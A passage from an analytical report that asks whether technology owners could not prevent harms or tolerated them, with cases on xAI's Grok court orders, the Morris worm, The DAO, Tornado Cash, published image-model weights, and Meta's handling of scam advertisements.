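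The court noticed that the companies had contradicted themselves by saying both that Grok could not generate child abuse material and that nobody could technically guarantee complete compliance. They admitted that they had not tested prompts that specified a child's age, because making such images is illegal. That is a real obstacle, but without those tests they had little basis for their assurance.

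The order required xAI to withdraw Grok from X if it could not control it precisely, so the judge did not have to decide whether a good enough filter was possible. This puts the burden on the owner, which knows the system best. But the order covers every violation, and no large image service can promise to have none. If a court enforced it strictly, one clever user could cause everyone on X to lose Grok, including people who only ask it questions.

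Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is seeking something similar for herself. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that she has asked the High Court in London to order "effective and permanent technical measures" against sexualised images of her. Blocking images of one known face should be easier than judging consent for everyone, though a filter would still have to recognise her in altered pictures.

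xAI has meanwhile tried to place responsibility on users. In July, it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse material, while other people were suing xAI over what Grok produced (Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Both could be at fault, since a user's guilt doesn't show that the company took reasonable care.

Regulators have been slower than the Dutch court. Canada's privacy commissioner provisionally found that xAI had not built in proper safeguards from the start, and saw no evidence yet that the new restrictions worked. The European Commission's investigation, which began in January, was still open in December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had also reached no finding by 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet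 Unlimited Company* (2026). In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site in Britain. Blocking X would be a far blunter measure than switching off a single feature, which xAI could have done in the first week of January but declined to do.

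## Programs and models that cannot be recalled after release

Unlike Grok, some programs run on computers their authors don't control, so deleting the original leaves every other copy working. A platform can still use filters against users who keep re-uploading a banned video, but a program's author may have no similar tool after release.

### A worm that its author could not call back

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers. A worm is a program that runs on its own and sends working copies of itself to other machines. Morris's worm got into machines through flaws in common software and by guessing passwords, and each copy then looked for more machines. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the judgment in his criminal appeal, he wanted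 to show how poor network security was.

Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, studied reconstructions of the code and found nothing in it meant to destroy files or steal information. The worm did harm by making too many copies of itself. It infected a university computer in Utah at 11:49 p.m., and within an hour about 100 processes were waiting to run, when fewer than ten was normal for that time of night. Princeton's main machine crashed.

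Morris had tried to keep the worm from copying itself onto the same computer more than once. It was designed to check each computer for an existing copy and move on if the computer reported one. But Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by programming them to report a copy falsely. According to the court, he therefore had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported a copy.

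Morris badly underestimated how often his worm would check whether a computer was already infected. One machine at the University of Chicago logged over 225 infection attempts from Cornell computers in seven and a half hours. The worm was programmed to copy itself onto an already infected machine one time in seven, so 225 checks of such a machine would have added about 32 extra copies. Morris expected copies to disappear when people shut their computers down, but people typically did so only every week or two.

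*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes the rule differently. When two copies met on a machine, one was supposed to quit, but only after spending some time guessing passwords. One copy in seven became "immortal" and never checked for others. Spafford thought this was probably the main reason machines filled up. On both accounts, Morris most likely added the rule to defeat an easy way of stopping the worm.

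### The warning that arrived too late

When Morris realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 on Thursday morning, Sudduth posted an anonymous message to a mailing list for network specialists. It began, "There may be a virus loose on the internet", and listed three steps that would stop the worm from spreading. *Tour of the Worm*, another contemporary report, quotes the apology "I'm sorry", which Sudduth passed on for Morris.

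The worm had overloaded the machines that had to carry the message. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an account from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes a delay of 20 hours at one relay and another six before the message reached MIT. The time stamps it reproduces suggest a longer delay, with the message arriving at 5:59 on Saturday morning, about 50 hours after Sudduth sent it. By then, programmers at Berkeley had published fixes for all the flaws.

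A prompt warning would have helped, because Sudduth's three steps covered a flaw that most of the people fighting the worm did not understand until Thursday evening. Berkeley's first repair, which went out about two and a half hours after his message, left that flaw open. It closed only one of the worm's ways in, and machines at Purdue University that had installed it were infected again.

Morris could also have used the telephone. At 6:45 that morning, the astronomer Clifford Stoll called the National Computer Security Center, a government body whose chief scientist was Morris's father. A call from Morris a few hours earlier would have given experts the most reliable description of the worm available. It would not have stopped any copies, because administrators had to clean their own machines. Many had disconnected them from the network to keep the worm out, so those machines could not receive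 fixes over the network. The notice at MIT's Media Lab said that e-mail would stay off until someone found a cure and a way to announce it without e-mail.

Nobody knows how many computers the Morris worm infected. The widely cited figure of 6,000 began with a guess at MIT that 10% of its own 2,000 machines were infected. Journalists then applied that percentage to the whole internet.

Morris could have built in a way to stop the worm, as researchers at Xerox had done almost a decade earlier with worms that did useful work on idle office computers. One night a small Xerox worm malfunctioned, and by morning about 100 machines had crashed, some of them behind locked doors. The researchers had prepared for an emergency, and they stopped every copy by sending a single message over the network.

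A shutdown signal would have let any administrator who discovered it stop Morris's worm, which he had designed to be hard to kill. That design was part of the reason he could not stop the worm himself on Thursday morning. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without permission, but not that he meant to do damage. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

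### Contracts that nobody can change

Morris's worm died out once administrators had cleaned and repaired their machines, but the people who run a blockchain's computers have agreed in advance to keep every program running. A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many independent computers hold and check. Ethereum, one of the largest, also stores programs called smart contracts, which can receive and pay out its currency, ether, without anyone's approval.

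Every participating computer holds the same code and should get the same result from it. If a developer alters the code on his machine, the others reject his results. He can keep control only by planning for it, for example by having users deal with a small program, called a proxy, that passes their requests to a second program he can replace. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that a developer who leaves out such a mechanism at the start can never add it. A developer who has kept control can permanently give it up later.

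In the spring of 2016, thousands of people put ether worth about $150 million into The DAO, a smart contract on Ethereum that was to work as an investment fund, with investors voting on what to back. On 17 June, an attacker exploited a mistake in its code and began withdrawing ether that belonged to other investors. The fund's creators understood the mistake within hours but could not correct the code, and the attacker took 3.6 million ether, about a third of the fund.

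The fund's rules made the attacker wait about four weeks before moving the ether any further, which left time to respond. Volunteers used the same mistake to move most of the remaining money to safety. Ethereum's developers then wrote a new version of the network's software that assigned the stolen ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. The change took effect on 20 July, after a majority of the network installed the new software. A minority refused on principle, and their version of the record, in which the attacker kept the ether, survives as Ethereum Classic.

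None of the DAO's creators could change its contract alone, but the network could do so collectively. "Immutable" therefore means only that no one person can change a contract. But a network can seldom agree to rewrite its own record. It did in 2016, when the theft was recent, the sum was huge, the stolen ether had not been moved on, and many of the people deciding had lost money themselves. Every such reversal also gives users less reason to trust that the record is final, which is most of what a blockchain offers them.

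### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts for hiding where ether came from. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a pool, receives a kind of password, and later withdraws the same amount to a different account. If 50 people have paid in, an observer who sees a withdrawal knows only that one of the 50 probably made it.

Some people have good reasons to hide their cryptocurrency transactions. One Tornado Cash user donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would trace the donation to him. Criminals also want to hide their transactions, including the Lazarus Group, hackers working for North Korea who have stolen nearly $1 billion in cryptocurrency. In August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use, and six users sued.

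In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the appeals judge Don Willett (2024) ruled for the users on behalf of the Fifth Circuit. The 1977 law at issue let the Treasury block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. Willett reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep other people from using it. The developers could once update the pools, but they permanently gave up that power in 2020, in a public "ceremony" with over 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could shut anyone out of the pools, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions.

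The Treasury replied that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, much as an author profits from a copyright. Willett found that the fees came from a separate contract, which kept a register of middlemen who helped users withdraw anonymously. The developers could still change that contract, and using it was optional. Willett also accepted that the government had good reason to worry about money laundering, and suggested Congress might want to update the law.

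The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The judgment is good evidence that the developers could not control the pools in 2022. But the court was interpreting one word in a statute, and did not decide whether the developers were to blame for giving up their control or what else they could have done.

### What Roman Storm could still do

In 2023, prosecutors in New York charged Roman Storm, one of the three founders of Tornado Cash, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The case went to trial. Prosecutors argued that the founders ran the website through which most people used the pools and could have checked customers there, so they did not need to show that Storm could change the pools themselves. The founders added a filter to the site in April 2022 to block accounts under sanctions, but prosecutors said they knew it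 would be easy to evade.

Storm's lawyers said he had written software and never held anyone's money. Anyone with the technical skill could use the pools without the website or put up a similar one, so closing his site would not have stopped the North Koreans.

The founders were probably right about the North Koreans, who are skilled and determined, but a website matters more to people with less skill and determination. When the sanctions took effect in 2022, the site went offline and use of the pools fell sharply, though it never stopped. The sanctions also gave lawful users a new reason to stay away, so the missing website can't explain the whole fall. But the fall suggests that the founders could still have reduced the harm by taking the site down themselves. The donor to Ukraine would then have lost an easy way to use the pools, as would the thieves.

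On 6 August 2025, the jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, and could not agree on the other two. The verdict did not settle whether he could have kept criminals out of the pools, because a business can break licensing law either way. Anyone could still use the pools a week later. That autumn, Storm's lawyers asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

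In May 2024, a Dutch court convicted another Tornado Cash founder, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court held him responsible for how Tornado Cash worked because he had helped design it without effective barriers against criminals. He appealed.

### Published model weights

A developer who publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot control the copies that people download and run on their own computers. These copies work without a connection to the developer, send it no information, and don't change when it deletes the original. The developer can supply a filter with the model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use the filter.

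The clearest harm so far is the use of image models to make sexual images of children. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, reported that in a single month on one forum, its analysts had found nearly 3,000 AI-generated images that broke British law. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them. The IWF also confirmed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

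These figures count only what analysts found, so they depend partly on where the charity looked and leave out images that people kept private. They also don't show how much of the material came from published weights and how much from services such as Grok, whose owners could have blocked it. A company can't refuse requests made to a copy of its model on somebody's laptop, because it never sees them.

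The image model Stable Diffusion shows how little it achieves to withdraw a model after release. The start-up Runway published version 1.5 in October 2022. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a public dataset used to train such models included links to over 1,000 verified images of child abuse. In August 2024, Runway removed the model from the main site that hosted it, after people had downloaded it millions of times. Existing users kept their copies, and new users could still find one with slightly more effort.

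Releasing a safer version doesn't replace the old one either. In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, having removed most sexual images from the training data. Many users disliked the results and stayed with version 1.5. A company that updates its own service, as OpenAI did with its flattering model, changes the product for everyone, but when the weights are published, users choose whether to update. Those who want the dangerous version are the least likely to do so.

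Developers therefore have to do most of their safety work before release. They can remove abuse images from the training data. They can also keep pictures of children separate from all sexual material, so that a model does not learn to combine the two. They can first offer the model through their own service, watch what people try to do with it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. People who have the weights may be able to undo these measures by training the model further, but the measures make misuse harder, so fewer people can manage it.

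Testing is more difficult because making the images is itself a crime, as xAI told the court in Amsterdam. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting approved developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation test models legally. If other countries do the same, developers will find it harder to claim they could not have known what a model would produce.

After a model is released, hosting sites can remove versions that users have adapted for abuse, platforms can block known abusive images, and police can prosecute the people who make them. These measures reduce the harm, as closing a cryptocurrency mixer's website does, but the developer controls few of them.

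### Does giving up control count as inability?

Runway could not have deleted other people's copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024, and the founders of Tornado Cash could not have closed its pools in 2022. Neither a fine nor a court order would have changed that. On one view, they were strictly unable to do so, like a doctor who has no penicillin, and how they became unable is a separate question.

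The opposing view is that being unable to stop a harm does not excuse an owner who chose to be unable to stop it. If the cook with the burning pan had thrown away his fire blanket because it looked ugly in the kitchen, he would be just as helpless against the fire, but few people would excuse him. Courts often reason this way about drunk drivers. If a driver was too drunk to brake in time, they blame him for deciding to drive.

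The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different dates. It makes sense to ask whether Runway should have published the model in 2022, but not to blame it for failing to recall copies in 2024. On the day of release, an owner of this kind still has its most effective option, which is not to release. If it foresees a harm and releases anyway, it has tolerated the harm in advance. If it could have foreseen the harm but didn't look, it was unprepared. It has the doctor's excuse only if nobody could reasonably have predicted the harm. Morris foresaw that his worm might multiply, since he wrote a rule to limit it, but he weakened the rule to keep others from stopping the worm.

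Giving up control can still be the right decision. If the founders of Tornado Cash had kept the power to change its pools, a thief with their passwords might have emptied the pools, and a hostile government might have forced the founders to expose their users. Giving up that power also protected users from the founders themselves. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives people similar protection, since it cannot later raise the price, withdraw the model, or read what they type.

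Open release also lets researchers examine a model closely, including for safety problems, and lets hospitals use one without sending patients' records to an outside company. It makes small firms and poorer countries less dependent on a few large suppliers. Defenders also argue that one more model adds little harm when similar ones are already public. In July 2024, the NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended watching for risks instead.

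The argument that releasing a model adds little harm when similar models are already available is much stronger for the tenth image model of a given quality than for the first. Each developer can also justify a release by pointing to earlier ones, so the total harm can grow even though no single release adds much.

Publishing a model's weights has other benefits, but they have to outweigh a harm that may last for years. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a model will do serious harm for as long as people can use it. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and takes two months to notice the harm and withdraw the model, the expected duration of harm is 0.2 months. If the developer publishes the weights and copies stay in use for five years, the expected duration is six months, or 30 times as long. A developer might reasonably accept that for a model that translates medical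 leaflets, but would need a much better reason to accept it for an image model trained on unchecked pictures from the internet.

The law may also reward owners for giving up control. Bloomberg Law points out that under *Van Loon*, the Treasury cannot sanction unchangeable contracts, but it may still be able to sanction those that a developer can update. A developer who keeps the ability to update a contract in order to deal with criminals may thus face more legal risk than one who gives it up. Courts could remove much of this advantage by judging the decision to give up control as well as what the owner could do afterwards, as the Dutch court did with Pertsev.

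## Scam advertisements on Meta: the evidence that a harm was tolerated

Meta can stop any advertisement on Facebook or Instagram, whereas a developer cannot take back a model it has published. Meta takes the advertiser's money, runs the auction for the space, and shows the ad from its own computers. Even so, people see a vast number of ads there for fake investments, bogus health products, and schemes with false celebrity endorsements.

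Most of what outsiders know about how Meta handles scam ads comes from internal documents that Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described in late 2025. Their articles won a Pulitzer Prize, and the prize's organizers have republished them. In the documents, Meta's staff wrote down how much fraud they thought there was, what would reduce it, and what that would cost. But Reuters chose which passages to quote, and Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said they gave a selective view that distorted the company's approach.

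### What happens to a suspected fraudster

A customer needs only a user account to buy most ads, and anyone can open one with a name, a birthdate, and an e-mail address or phone number. Meta's software estimates how likely the advertiser is to be committing fraud. If the estimate is at least 95%, Meta bans the advertiser. If the estimate is lower but the advertiser still seems suspicious, Meta lets it keep advertising but charges it more to win an ad auction. Meta introduced this surcharge, which it calls a "penalty bid", in 2024.

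In a hypothetical example, a fraudster wins 100 auctions at $10 each and pays Meta $1,000. With the surcharge, the fraudster pays $15 each and wins only 60 auctions, for a total of $900. People see 40% fewer of the fraudster's ads, but Meta's income from them falls by only 10%. Stone described a similar pattern, saying that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

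The surcharge therefore probably does some good. But Meta also earns more from each remaining ad when it suspects the advertiser of fraud. And because Meta matches ads to users' interests, someone who clicks on one scam ad is likely to see more of them.

### What a 95% threshold implies

Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, *C* the cost of banning an honest advertiser, and *L* the cost of leaving a fraudster in business. Banning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and not banning has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Banning is the better choice when

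*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

If the two mistakes were equally bad, the owner should ban anyone who was more likely than not to be a fraudster. A threshold of 0.95 makes sense only if *C* is 19 times *L*. If each fraudster took $10,000 from victims, wrongly banning an honest advertiser would have to do $190,000 of damage to justify that threshold. Out of 100 advertisers with a score of 90%, about 90 would be fraudsters, and Meta would keep selling ads to those fraudsters to avoid banning the other ten.

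A wrongful ban could force a small shop that finds all its customers on Facebook to close. But Meta can reinstate a shop it banned by mistake, while fraud victims often never get their money back, so a ratio of 19 to 1 is hard to justify if victims' losses count in full.

The formula leaves out the surcharge. Including it makes the high threshold somewhat more reasonable. Suppose the surcharge halves the harm a fraudster does and costs an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban would. Replacing the surcharge with a ban then prevents only another 0.5 × *L* of harm for each fraudster and adds 0.9 × *C* in costs for each honest advertiser. A 95% threshold now implies that *C* is about 10.6 times *L*. The calculation also assumes the software's probabilities are accurate, and nothing in the Reuters articles suggests that anyone at Meta chose the threshold this way.

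Meta was more lenient with customers who spent more. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down. Banning a big honest advertiser by mistake does more damage, but a big fraudster also does more harm, and if *C* and *L* are both 100 times larger, the threshold stays the same.

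Big accounts run more ads, so they may collect more mistaken strikes. If the software wrongly flags one ad in 1,000, an honest company with 500,000 ads will get 500 strikes. That is a good reason to count strikes per ad, but not to let an account collect them indefinitely. Meta's leniency is easier to explain if it was also considering the income it would lose. Four fraudulent campaigns that it removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

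### Revenue from scams, and a limit on losing it

In late 2024, Meta staff projected that 10.1% of the company's revenue that year, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. They estimated that Meta showed people 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found that the true figure was lower, but declined to give it. *Meta has a scam problem*, published in the newsletter Platformer, reports that Meta told the newsletter fraud accounted for less than 10% of revenue, but didn't give an exact figure. That could be true even if the original estimate was right, since the 10.1% also included illegal gambling and other banned products. The $7 billion from higher-risk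 scam ads alone would be about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

In February 2025, Meta staff recorded a limit on how much revenue the team vetting suspicious advertisers could cost the company. For the first half of the year, the limit was 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion, including income lost from honest ads blocked by mistake. Higher-risk scam ads brought in about $3.5 billion every six months, so the limit was less than 4% of that income.

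The team could have blocked more than 4% of the ads, though, because the next bidder takes the space when Meta blocks an ad. If the next bidder pays 90% as much, Meta loses a tenth of what the scammer would have paid. The team could then have blocked ads worth $1.35 billion, or nearly 40% of the total, without exceeding the limit. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager in charge seems to have treated it as more than a forecast, telling colleagues, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

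After presenting a plan to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, Meta executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026, and 5.8% in 2027. Meeting the last target would still leave more than half of the original share. Staff worried that a sudden loss of this income would upset the company's business projections, and the plan concentrated on countries where Meta expected regulators to act soon, though the difficulty of the work might also explain the slow targets.

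Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion. In November 2024, they noted that the higher-risk ads earned $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. They also wrote that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

### The team that halved banned ads from China

China's government does not let its citizens use Facebook but lets Chinese companies advertise there to people abroad. Meta earned $18.4 billion from these advertisers in 2024. According to Meta's staff, about 19% of the money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, and China was the source of about a quarter of all such ads on Meta's platforms.

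Meta sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies, which supply smaller agencies, so many of the final customers never deal with Meta directly. The large agencies' accounts had special protection. When Meta's software flagged one of their ads, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

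In 2024, Meta set up a team to deal with banned ads from China. The share fell by about half within six months and later rose again:

| Period | Banned ads' share of revenue from China | Yearly value at 2024 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crackdown, 2024 | 19% | $3.5 billion |
| End of 2024 | 9% | $1.7 billion |
| Mid-2025 | About 16% | $2.9 billion |

Late in 2024, Meta asked the team to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to one document. Meta then disbanded the team and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. It also lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese agencies. The newly approved agencies brought in $240 million a year in advertising, half of which broke Meta's rules, and Meta reimposed the freeze before the end of the year.

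In February 2025, managers gave up on making Chinese ads as clean as those from elsewhere and decided only to keep China's share of the worldwide harm from rising. That May, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month. More than three-quarters of that amount came from accounts with the agencies' special protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million a month, and first checked that colleagues working on advertising growth did not object.

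Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered Meta to disband it. According to Stone, Zuckerberg had told teams to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China, and Meta dropped the aim of parity to concentrate on the most dangerous harms worldwide. Stone said that over 18 months Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners, usually before anyone saw them, and that it paid lower commissions to agencies that brought in too many banned ads. He said that the figures from May were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts. Lazarus (2025), *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, also quotes him as saying that the teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud.

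The team may well have been temporary, but that does not explain why Meta let the share climb back to 16% without restoring the team. A better objection is that nobody ran a controlled experiment. Several things changed at once, including the freeze on agencies, and fraudsters might have found ways around the team if it had stayed. Staff expected advertisers to move to other accounts after the closures in May. Still, the fall in the share shows that Meta could greatly reduce banned ads, at least for a few months, and the staff's discussions show that revenue was one reason it did not do more. Rob Leathern, who once led Meta's work on advertising integrity, told Lazarus that the company could measure violations by agency and drop the worst agencies.

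### Checking who the advertisers are

Meta could also make every advertiser prove its identity. Without such checks, an advertiser that Meta bans can sign up again under another name. Google began moving towards verifying all its advertisers in 2020, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta's staff estimated that they could introduce universal checks in any country within six weeks. They estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of Meta's total revenue, because it would have to turn away some advertisers. At 2024 revenue, that loss would be as much as $7.9 billion a year, though some of it would be money from fraud.

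In 2023, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products, and in 2024 it extended the requirement to all advertisers. Regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, so Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline. Singapore also made verification compulsory.

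Published figures on the results range from 29% to over 90%, but they measure different things:

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 29% | Meta's internal tests | Immediate fall in scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore after verification |
| 96% | Taiwan's digital ministry | Fall in the rate of investment scam ads over about a year |
| 94% | Taiwan's digital ministry | Fall in the rate of ads impersonating people over about a year |
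| Over 90% | Singapore police, February 2024 | Share of social media fraud victims who met the scam on Facebook or Instagram |

The figure from Singapore's police is not evidence for or against verification. Taiwan's figures cover only two kinds of scam, and the ministry credits several measures, including its own AI system for scanning ads and a website where citizens can report them. Of the four, Meta's 29% is the best estimate of the effect of verification alone. But it measures only the immediate effect, and Meta had an interest in showing that an expensive rule achieved little.

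Some of the harm also moved abroad. Suppose a fraudster has $900 to spend equally in Taiwan, Thailand and Japan. If Taiwan blocks the ad, Meta's software can move the $300 meant for Taiwan to the other two countries, so their residents see 50% more of the ad and Meta earns as much as before. Meta's experiments found such shifts, and staff wrote in March 2025 that the harm would move along with the revenue. The fall in Taiwan therefore overstates how much verification in one country reduces fraud worldwide. Verification everywhere could still work, because an advertiser blocked in every country would have nowhere else to go on Meta, though it might move to another platform.

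Horwitz saw the difference between countries when he tested the system in November 2025. Through agencies connected to Meta's Chinese partners, he placed ads offering a return of 10% a week, which compounds to over 14,000% a year. Meta would not let him advertise in Taiwan or Singapore, but it showed the ads to more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Its software also offered to improve the ads with AI and suggested a line about earning a steady income from a "proven system".

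Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools that had more effect. In Meta's own tests, at least 71% of scam ads remained at first, which supports his point. But that is a reason to combine verification with other measures, and even a 29% fall would be large for a company that shows billions of scam ads a day.

In November 2024, staff proposed that Meta aim to verify all advertisers. They planned to announce this goal in early 2025, but postponed the announcement and then cancelled it after leaders changed their minds. A year later, Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. The new goal suggests that wider verification was affordable, though Meta may have found cheaper ways to do it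 since 2024.

### Cleaning the search results

Regulators in Japan judged Meta partly by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads it shows. To avoid a verification law like Taiwan's, Meta's staff worked out which words and celebrity names Japanese users searched for. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Eventually they went four days without finding any. Japan did not require verification, and Meta adopted the method in other countries.

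Stone said this was not misleading, because ads deleted from the library also disappear from Facebook and Instagram. They do disappear, and deleting them protected people. But suppose that 1,000 scam ads are running and 100 of them match the words regulators search for. Deleting those 100 removes 10% of the scam ads, but anyone searching for those words would think the problem had vanished. The staff knew this, since they wrote of making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

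### The part that is still hard

Fraudsters adapt to each measure. Propellerfish, a consultancy Meta hired to study its Chinese business, reported that advertisers can buy fake or stolen accounts, software that makes a scam look harmless, and AI-generated identity papers. Beijing Tengze, one of Meta's 200 biggest advertisers, gave an address that did not exist. Collecting a name and an address is therefore not enough, and a thorough check costs more and takes longer. Even a perfect identity check would not show whether an advertiser was honest.

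Many scams do not involve ads. Meta staff estimated that users encountered 22 billion of these a day, including false dating profiles and fake listings on Facebook Marketplace. In one case, a hacker took over the account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. One of her former colleagues lost C$40,000 because he thought he was talking to a trusted friend. Verifying advertisers would not have prevented this, because the account belonged to a real person. But the recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline, so it could have limited the damage by responding sooner.

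Sometimes Meta's rules were too narrow. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke the rules. The rest, which the rules allowed, included fake concert tickets and offers of 80% off designer clothes. A company can rewrite its rules, but it is difficult to ban fake sales without also catching shops that really are selling off old stock.

### Was the harm tolerated?

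Meta knew about the fraud, had ways to reduce it, and rejected some of them because of the cost. The fraud it could have prevented therefore fits the definition of a tolerated harm better than any earlier case in this report. Meta was strictly unable to prevent the remaining fraud.

Meta's main evidence that it did not tolerate scam ads is that user reports of them fell by 58% in the 18 months to November 2025. It also said it had removed more than 134 million scam ads that year, and the total reached 159 million by the end of December. Meta found 92% of those before anyone reported them, though that share leaves out the scam ads it missed.

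Reports could fall because people saw fewer scams or because they stopped reporting them. Platformer points out that users had reason to give up. In 2023, staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid reports a week, and they hoped to reduce that to 75%. Those reports were about messages from fraudsters, not ads, so they don't disprove Meta's figure. Some of the 58% fall probably reflected fewer scams, but Meta could have reduced the harm and still tolerated much of what remained.

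Meta could also argue that every company weighs costs, and that no law requires it to spend without limit to stop one more scam. That is a fair objection to treating every remaining scam as proof of guilt, but it is weaker here because much of the cost of stopping the scams was the loss of income from them. Tolerating a harm to avoid losing honest customers is easier to defend than tolerating it to keep fraudsters' money.

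### Courts and regulators

In December 2025, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands became the first to sue Meta over fraud on its platforms, according to the Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*. By September 2026, a judge was still considering whether the two sides should keep exchanging evidence while Meta sought to have the case dismissed (Simon, 2026). Santa Clara County in California also sued. Rhode Island followed on 22 October (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*), becoming the first state to do so, according to Now 93.3's *RI Attorney General Neronha Sues Meta For Fraudulent Advertisements* (2026).

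Private lawsuits have had mixed results, largely because of Section 230, an American law that usually protects websites from liability for what other people post. In March 2026, a federal judge let investors sue Meta over a share scam because they had plausibly alleged that the scammers made their ads with Meta's generative AI tools (Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026)). Another suit failed that week, at least for now, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped to create the ads (Eslinger (2026), *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*).

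Lawsuits over Meta's AI tools did not always go forward. In July, a federal judge dismissed two proposed class actions that blamed the tools for nearly $30 million in losses, because federal securities law barred the state-law claims (Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*). These decisions concern who may sue and under which law, not whether Meta could have stopped more of the scams.

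In July, Facebook users told an appeals court that Meta "has the capacity" to fight deceptive ads (MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026)). In September, Meta told a court that its terms of service did not promise "the impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)). Meta probably has the capacity to fight deceptive ads but not to block all misleading content.

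The biggest financial threat comes from the European Union. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Its investigators found that millions of scam ads had appeared billions of times in the EU (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual risk reports. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers' identities, let users report many suspected scams at once, and share early warnings with banks and others (Xinhua, *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act*, 2026).

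Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and pointed to the 159 million ads and 16 million scam-related accounts it had removed, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta can still respond before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. That is far above the $1 billion in penalties that Meta staff once expected, and more than they estimated the company earned in a year from its higher-risk scam ads.

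## How to tell inability from tolerance

Meta's internal documents showed outsiders how much its staff expected each remedy for scam ads to cost. Outsiders seldom see such estimates, and usually have to judge from a company's conduct whether it could have reduced a harm. Seven tests help, but each can give the wrong answer, so a conclusion is safest when several tests support it.

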